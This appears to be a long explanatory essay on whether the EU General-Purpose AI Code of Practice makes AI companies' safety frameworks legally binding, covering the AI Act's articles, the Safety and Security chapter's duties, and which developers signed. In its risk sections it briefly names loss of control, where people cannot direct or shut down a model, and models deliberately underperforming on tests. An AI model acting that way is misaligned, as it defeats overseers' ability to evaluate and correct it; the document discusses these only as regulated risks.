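# Does the EU Code of Practice turn AI companies' safety frameworks into law?

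## Voluntary safety frameworks, the AI Act and the legal force of the Code

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary rulebook for developers of large AI models, on 10 July 2025. It is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which binds them whether or not they sign the Code. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security (the chapter), calls for the makers of the most capable models to write down how they will test, limit and protect those models, to follow what they wrote, and to give the document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

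Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks on their own initiative. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface, comes close to saying that the EU has turned this voluntary practice into law. It calls the Code the first major effort to translate AI safety principles into "enforceable measures", but also describes it as "technically voluntary". Whether both descriptions can be right depends on a few provisions of the AI Act.

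### Where safety frameworks came from

A voluntary safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test, secure and limit its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic committed to put stronger safeguards in place before moving on to a model at the next level, and to pause if it had not done so. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

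At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a wider group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to publish such a framework, test models before deployment, invest in safety research and stop development if they could not guarantee safety. Soder and Prović note that the pledges came with no detailed guidance or oversight mechanism.

By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*. The list runs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia to Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, and more than half of the frameworks dated from that year. Most have the same parts:

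- evaluations meant to bring out everything a model can do
- capability thresholds that trigger extra protection
- security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model)
- a range of responses that goes up to halting deployment or development

The dangers they cover are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously.

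Bengio and colleagues also describe two weaknesses in the voluntary approach that explain why people might want a law. First, companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises. One study they cite found that companies did best on content provenance measures, such as watermarking, and worst on securing model weights. Second, many frameworks never connect a capability to the real-world harm it could cause, so the amount of risk a company will accept is only implied by the safeguards it chooses. A law could make companies keep their promises without fixing this second weakness.

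### Which models the AI Act covers

Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose AI model is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

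A model can enter this group in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Either its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model meets the capability test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). The provider must then notify the Commission.

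In remarks that accompany the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capability. In July 2025 Soder and Prović estimated that about 33 models were above the threshold. The gap is smaller than it looks because this figure counts models rather than companies, but the drafters plainly had a narrower group in mind than the threshold alone would give.

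It is less clear whether the law covers models that a company uses only in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos concluded from the Act's focus on the market that models trained and used purely for internal research fall outside the Code's scope, which he called a crucial gap. Yet the duty to manage systemic risk expressly covers risks that arise from a model's development. The two provisions are consistent if the duty applies to the earlier development of models that do reach the market, but they give little basis for applying it to models that never do.

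### Who wrote the Code

The AI Act is deliberately broad. It refers to the "state of the art" and to assessing systemic risks, but leaves the technical detail to other documents. In most EU product law, that detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Soder and Prović explain that this process can take years, while the rules for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025. A code of practice therefore served as a quicker substitute for standards.

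Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the work on safety and security. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two documents are not fully independent of each other. The Code went through four versions and came out more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

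The Commission organised the drafting of the Code and published it, but neither of the EU's two legislative bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, voted on it. Any legal force the Code has must therefore come from the articles of the AI Act that refer to it.

### What Article 55 demands, and of whom

The chain begins with four duties in Article 55(1), which apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, they come to this. A provider must:

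- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay
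- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack

These rules are legally binding whether or not a company signs anything, but they do not require a safety framework. Article 55(1) also does not require companies to fix capability thresholds in advance, bring in outside testers or publish a summary. Soder and Prović list a "safety and security framework" among the measures that the Act mandates, which goes further than the article. The commitment to write one is in the Code.

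A regulator could try to close the gap by interpretation, arguing, for example, that no company can seriously "assess and mitigate" the risks of a frontier model without a written plan, now that a dozen developers have one. The argument is plausible, but it would be easier to make if the phrase "state of the art" applied to risk management as a whole. In Article 55(1), it applies only to the protocols and tools for evaluating models.

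Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider "may rely on codes of practice" under Article 55(2) to demonstrate that it meets the four duties. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". *Article 53*, the European Commission's official text of the parallel article on basic duties, contains the same arrangement for documentation and copyright.

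A company that refuses the Code has the same four duties as a signatory and must show for itself that it fulfils them. The Act does not define what counts as "adequate" means of compliance. Article 55(2) does not stop a company from submitting its existing voluntary framework as evidence, and the Commission would then have to judge the framework on its merits. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, as the Commission notes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, must prove by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

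In practice, signing the Code has advantages. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by demonstrating compliance in other ways. According to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), by lawyers at DLA Piper, the Commission also undertook not to treat a signatory as being in breach, during the first year from August 2025, merely because it had not yet implemented every commitment. Soder and Prović think that companies that take their own route may face closer scrutiny and that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. If they are right, the Code will shape what the Commission expects even of companies that rejected it, though this influence would depend on the Commission's judgement in each case, and a court could disagree.

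### Adequacy, and a power that no longer exists

A code of practice can carry this weight only if it meets the conditions in Article 56. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the code must be assessed against those duties. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued its opinion that the Code met the requirements of both articles, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board's separate assessment was also favourable.

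The European Commission has said of a related code, on labelling AI-generated content, that without an adequacy assessment, adherence would not have "the same legal and supervisory value" as a way to show compliance. A finding of adequacy therefore makes the Code of Practice a recognised way to show compliance, but does not make its commitments compulsory.

The original Act gave the Commission a stronger option. Under the old Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for carrying out an EU law) and give it "general validity within the Union". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* still shows this wording beside its replacement. The Act never defined the phrase, but it was the best textual support for the idea that the Code might one day bind everyone. In July 2025, DLA Piper lawyers writing in Technology's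 Legal Edge expected the Commission to approve the Code this way.

The European Commission appears never to have formally approved the Code through an implementing act, which would have given it more legal force. The Commission bases the Code's status on the two adequacy assessments and mentions no such act. It can no longer approve the Code this way, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, removed the power. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that codes of practice have "limited legal effect", so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

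Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 clarifies that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this, but the second reference appears to be an error for 55(2).) A legal challenge based on the word "approved" is unlikely to succeed, but the outdated wording shows how much the Code's standing now depends on the Commission's published assessment.

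The Commission still has one way to make detailed rules binding on all providers. Under the current text, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 56*, it may lay down common rules for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code was ready in time and has passed its assessment, so as things stand the Commission could use this power only if the AI Office later found the Code inadequate.

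### Does signing give a presumption of conformity?

According to many accounts, the Code has a further legal effect. Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity" with Articles 53 and 55, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the law. The term has an established meaning in EU product law, where a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

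The claim that adherence to the Code gives providers a presumption of conformity is legally wrong. Article 55(2) gives that presumption to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". The preceding sentence, on codes of practice, mentions no presumption. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, acknowledge that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". DLA Piper lawyers reached the same conclusion in Technology's Legal Edge within weeks of the Code's publication. Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation has since confirmed that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital creates no rules of its own, but this one agrees with the operative text, and it is hard to see what argument remains for the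 claim.

Papadatos may still be right about how the AI Office will behave. With limited staff, it has good reason to look first at companies outside the Code, and less reason to pursue a signatory that has followed the chapter carefully. But this is a prediction about how officials will use their discretion, and they can change their minds. The Commission can therefore advertise "more legal certainty" than other ways of proving compliance offer, while the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, warns clients that the Code does not provide legal certainty, in the sense of a guarantee.

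The Commission may find that a signatory failed to mitigate a systemic risk even if the signatory kept every commitment in the chapter. Breaking a commitment is not in itself a breach of the law. The signatory would lose its most convenient evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act itself. Fines are for breaches of the AI Act, although AI Frontiers refers to fines for "violations of the Code".

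### Three tests

"The Code turns safety frameworks into law" is really several claims, and it helps to test them separately.

The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The duty to write a safety framework and follow it has a weaker legal footing, because it comes from the Code, which companies may decline to sign. It is fully a legal duty only if a company that abandoned or ignored its framework would, for that reason, be in breach of the Act.

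A rule that every developer must have a safety policy would change little if each developer could decide what level of danger its policy tolerates and rewrite the policy when a model came too close to that level. Whether the law or the company decides what the policies contain depends on the wording of the chapter's commitments and on what companies have put in their documents since signing.

The AI Office, independent testers and the public do not all have the same information with which to check a company's framework and enforce it. Article 55(3) applies confidentiality rules to the information that providers hand over, including trade secrets. The AI Office may therefore have a full account of a model's risks while everyone else has only what the company chooses, or has promised, to publish.

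## What the Safety and Security chapter requires of a signatory

The chapter, which the European Commission publishes on its page for the Code, has ten commitments, most with more detailed measures under them. They form a cycle in which a signatory writes a plan for managing risk, looks for the dangers of a particular model, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards if they are not, and reports to the AI Office. The steps and deadlines are fairly strict, but the company mostly decides how much danger is acceptable.

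### Writing the Framework

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which covers all its models with systemic risk. The document must include:

- the criteria the company will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and its reasons for choosing them
- the safeguards it would need at each level of capability
- an estimate of when it will have a model that passes the highest level its models have reached so far
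- the points during a model's life at which it will run lighter tests
- who in the company is responsible for what
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead

The company must confirm the Framework by obtaining its own internal approvals. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Framework does not need the AI Office's approval.

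At least once a year after release, the company must review whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is still adequate. The review must list any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. The measure on notifying the AI Office covers the Framework and its updates but does not mention this review.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model:

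- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

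The company must also consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. The company has more freedom here because it decides which of these risks are systemic for its model.

For each risk on its list, the company writes scenarios of how harm could come about, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or attackers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The rules for the estimate are much looser than those for testing. It can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

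### Deciding what is acceptable

Measure 4.1 matters most for who controls the content of a safety policy. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define in advance systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability that it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model helps people with no laboratory training complete a certain share of the steps in growing a virus. At least one tier must be above what the model can already do, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one.

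The company must also leave a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures, and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. But it chooses where each tier begins, how wide the margin is and how much risk it will tolerate.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment.

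CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical to define tiers in advance, because this stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. But Measure 1.3 allows a company to update its Framework, provided that it keeps the document state-of-the-art and records what it changed and why, and there is no waiting period after an update. A company could loosen a tier on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the AI Office the updated Framework the following Monday. Having to justify the change in writing is a real deterrent, but the AI Office might not learn of the change until after the release.

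### Safeguards and responsibilities

If a model needs safety measures, the company chooses them. The chapter requires only that they be appropriate and withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and limiting access to vetted customers.

The security rules are more concrete. Each company must set a goal that names the attackers it will be able to keep out. These always include insiders and a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company has to prepare for state-backed hackers only if it expects them to attack. An appendix lists protections, such as encrypting the model's weights and running background checks on staff, and a company can use others if they achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt from these rules if it is less capable than a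 model whose weights anyone can download.

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign clear responsibility for systemic risk at every level. One way to satisfy its main measure is to have a board committee oversee the risk and an executive who does not also run research or product development monitor it. Companies may use a different structure if it meets the same requirement.

### Reports to the AI Office

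For each model, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. The company must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine the evidence themselves.

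The company must submit the report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit it up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim report without delay that includes its reasons for going ahead. Either way, the AI Office has no time to review the report before the public gets the model.

A company must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

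Commitment 9 requires the company to report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

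### A worked example

Suppose that an invented company, Alder, is about to release its first model with systemic risk.

| Date | What happens | Rule in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August to 3 September 2027 | Alder holds a public call for outside evaluators | A call open for 20 business days is the example of a proper search |
| 6 September | Alder notifies the Commission about the model | The four weeks for the Framework begin |
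| 4 October | Last day to confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification; the other limit, two weeks before release, falls on 2 November |
| 4 to 29 October | Outside evaluators test the model | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests |
| 11 October | Last day to send the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirmation on 4 October |
| 16 November | Release | Model Report due |
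| 7 December | Last day for a delayed Model Report | 15 business days after release, with an interim report first |
| 12 January 2028 | Alder learns that its model was involved in a serious cyber breach | The five days for an initial report begin |
| 17 January | Last day for the initial incident report | Five days after becoming aware |
| 14 February | Next incident report, if the incident is unresolved | At least every four weeks |
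| 16 May | Updated Model Report, if none of the exceptions applies | Six months after a report filed at release |
| 16 November | Last day for the yearly review of the Framework | 12 months after release |

In October the evaluators find that the model has reached the second of Alder's three tiers for cyber offence. Alder's Framework calls for identity checks and output filters at that tier. Alder adds them, assesses the model again, finds the risk acceptable and releases it on schedule.

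The January breach could be a reason to rewrite the Model Report and bring forward the yearly review. Once Alder has dealt with the incident, it has 60 days to file a final report.

The chapter sets almost every date in the table, but not where Alder's second tier begins or whether identity checks are enough. An official who thought the model belonged in the third tier would have to argue that Alder's reasoning was inadequate, because there are no official tiers to measure the model against.

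### Outside evaluators and the two exits

Appendix 3.5 requires a company to have external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they must have expertise in the risk they are testing for. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

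The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for harm to arise, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also know the reference model thoroughly, which in practice usually means having built it. A company releasing its most capable model yet would struggle to meet these conditions.

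A weakness is that companies can use any model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 as the reference, even if it never went through the chapter's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. The requirement about new harm scenarios partly addresses this objection, though the company applies the test itself.

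The second exception seems easier to abuse. It applies when a company fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The company may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment and explain itself in the Model Report. The chapter does not address a search that fails because evaluators found the company's contract terms unacceptable. The AI Office could say that such a search was not a genuine effort, though probably after the release.

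Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further testing, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the public gets to see

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe model, or a Framework summary if all their models are similarly safe.

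The better reading of the Code is that publication helps to assess risk, because outside researchers can spot errors that officials miss. A company could still argue that publication is never necessary, since the AI Office already has the full documents. The company decides first whether publication is necessary, and a member of the public who disagrees cannot see what is missing. CSET concludes that the limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny.

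### How far the chapter goes beyond voluntary frameworks

Two days after the chapter's publication, Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, argued in AI Frontiers that it improved on the voluntary frameworks of the time in several ways. No company's framework then fully covered the four risks the chapter specifies. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

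Papadatos put even more weight on risk modelling and estimation. Companies usually only compared test results with a capability threshold. The chapter also requires them to describe how a capability could lead to harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. This addresses a weakness in voluntary frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report* also identified. He also welcomed the requirement to define tiers in advance, the outside evaluators and the deadlines for reporting incidents.

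His comparison is largely accurate about the process. It overstates the transparency requirement, because he wrote that companies "must publish" summaries and left out the condition in Measure 10.2.

ALLAI is more critical, concluding that the Framework and Model Report "effectively formalise existing industry practices" such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The two views can be reconciled. The drafters took the form of the documents and the idea of capability thresholds from the companies, then added risks, tests and analysis that many companies had skipped. But they also kept the practice of letting each company set its own thresholds, which is the feature that matters most to ALLAI.

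### Is the chapter too vague to bind anyone?

Critics have two complaints, and defenders answer one better than the other. The first is that safeguards must be "appropriate" and tests "state-of-the-art", terms that leave a company's lawyers much room for interpretation. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the drafters cut detail about frameworks from the final version and relied more on general principles, which leaves "a lack of clarity".

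The second complaint is that companies decide which risks to society are tolerable, which ALLAI considers unacceptable. It also maintains that no systemic risk is ever acceptable, but this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and mitigate such risks but not to eliminate them. ALLAI's objection to companies setting the limits is much stronger, and Papadatos concedes it. He contrasts AI with aviation, where the US regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He thinks regulators should work towards similar limits for AI, but that the science of AI risk is still too immature to set them for every risk.

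The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a safeguard that does not work is not appropriate, however cheap or common it is. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond "best practice", which is what developers of these models generally accept as the best method, so companies cannot meet a state-of-the-art requirement just by copying one another. Even with these definitions, competent experts could still disagree about whether a given test is at the forefront.

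Companies must also justify their tiers in the Framework and each release in the Model Report, and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies still decide what counts as an adequate justification, and that value judgements can pass as technical method. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. This treats the model as able to do what it declined to do, which reflects a judgement that overestimating danger is better than missing it.

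The example supports Martino Lena's argument less than it seems to. A signatory must tell the AI Office how it scored its tests, so the AI Office would see this choice. The signatory must also give evaluators the resources to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. But she is right that nothing requires the company to label the choice as a judgement about which error is worse, or to present it in a form that officials can compare across companies. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise and have companies explain their choice at each one.

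Under the chapter's rule of interpretation, signatories agree to read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This rule helps against a company that exploits a gap in the drafting, for example by loosening a risk tier the day before a release or offering evaluators terms that nobody would accept. It helps less against a company that sincerely believes a high level of risk is tolerable, because the purpose does not specify how far risk must be reduced.

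The European Commission has begun to fill in some of the detail. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets Commitment 8 from its wording, context and purpose, and gives a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility within a company. A week earlier, the AI Office reported on a July workshop about a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results as the office's current views, which may change. If the AI Office adopts clear scores, companies will find it harder to choose a friendly evaluator or claim that no qualified one exists.

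The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, announces a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The questions include what these evaluators may publish and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings. Signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July session on assessing models' risks using information about how people use them.

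These efforts make the chapter more precise about who manages risk, who tests models and what evidence they use. They do not set a level of acceptable risk, so they do little to answer ALLAI's complaint. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years. A review could add common tiers, but the Commission would then have to invite companies to sign the new text, and companies that preferred their own tiers could refuse.

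## Which companies signed, which refused, and what their frameworks now say

Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole Code. The European Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies in September 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

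None of these companies appears to have changed its position since 2025. Two lesser-known signatories, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing, were on the list that the European Commission (2025) published that August but are no longer on it. They may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or left for another reason, such as closing down. Probably far fewer companies must write a Framework than are on the list, because a company can sign the chapter without having a model with systemic risk.

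### The companies' reasons

Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign because the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability. It said the Frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible, since the industry is still working out how to assess the risks.

OpenAI gave a similar reason in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, writing that signing reinforced safety measures it already had, including its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2025) also cited the Code in a letter that August, which urged California not to duplicate the rules of similar democracies and pointed out that the Code already had requirements like many of those the state was considering.

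Google was more reluctant. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said only that the company would likely sign. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Mistral committed before Anthropic. Neither Mistral nor Amazon seems to have published detailed reasons for signing.

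xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright rules an over-reach. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported the statement for Reuters.

Meta refused to sign. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes the company's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the Code creates "legal uncertainties" and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The complaint about scope has some basis, since the Act itself does not require a safety framework. Legal uncertainty is a less convincing reason to stay out, because a company outside the Code has even less guidance on how to meet the same legal duties.

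DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu do not appear to have explained why they did not sign the Code. Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but has not done so according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The list also includes Mistral, which signed the Code, among the companies that have not kept this promise.

### What the Commission offered

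The European Commission told signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. It also said they would get time to implement measures that take longer, such as those on cybersecurity, with help from the AI Office.

The Commission suggests that companies proving compliance by means other than the Code do a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. Meta's measures could therefore be compared with the Code even though Meta refused to sign it. Companies that take this route may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

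Signing also gives the Commission commitments it can hold a company to. In April 2026 the Commission was in talks with Anthropic about the company's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. A Commission spokesman said that Anthropic's commitment to the Code obliged it to assess and mitigate risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

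### Did companies change what they do?

Companies may have signed because the chapter mostly described what they already did. If so, their documents should have changed little since July 2025. If they instead accepted real constraints in return for legal certainty, the documents should contain new commitments that they would have had little reason to make without the Code.

The announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI favour the second explanation, though a company has an obvious interest in presenting a new rule as something it invented. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* offers some independent support. It draws on the public documents of more than a dozen companies, collecting passages relevant to individual safety measures in a draft of the Code. But a measure can have a precedent at one company and be new to all the others, and the study does not assess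 whether any company complied.

The clearest evidence of change is a framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators, separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, about two months before enforcement began. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the public summary of the Framework that the chapter requires and the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

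Several parts of OpenAI's framework come directly from the Code. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, with the same three exceptions as in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. If its yearly review finds that it has not followed the Code, OpenAI will draw up and carry out a plan to fix the problem.

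On other points OpenAI promises less than the chapter requires. The chapter calls for capability tiers for four risks. The document describes three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It also says it "may" seek input from independent evaluators, whereas the chapter normally requires outside testing. The unredacted version at the AI Office could be more complete, but on the public evidence OpenAI has not fully implemented the chapter.

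Anthropic split its policies earlier, in December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements", and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The December announcement did not mention manipulation among the risks the framework covered. By July 2026 Anthropic listed manipulation among those risks, but the voluntary policy still had no threshold for manipulation or cyber offence.

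Some of this may be due to California's law rather than the Code, since both companies wrote one document for both jurisdictions and Anthropic timed its own to the Californian deadline. The addition of manipulation is better evidence of European influence, because the chapter requires companies to assess it and Anthropic's earlier policy had left it out.

Google's case is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the Code's measures, dates the third version of Google DeepMind's framework to 22 September 2025. Researchers who later compared twelve companies' frameworks found that only Google DeepMind's covered manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the change, but Google could have made it anyway.

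The Code therefore seems to have added risks, procedures and paperwork to companies' existing frameworks, but there is much less evidence that it changed where they set their limits. OpenAI says its new document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

### What Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy

On 24 February 2026, about seven months after saying it would sign the Code, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewrite also turned Anthropic's own promise to protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry, and removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy.

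Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- tests often could not show whether a model had passed a capability threshold
- the political climate had turned against regulation
- one company could not meet the highest safeguards alone

It also argued in the policy that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful developers could take the lead.

The change was smaller than it first looked. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the old policy already had an escape clause that let the company lower them if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively, but came to see it more favourably because of these reports and Anthropic's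 openness about what it would not do alone. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

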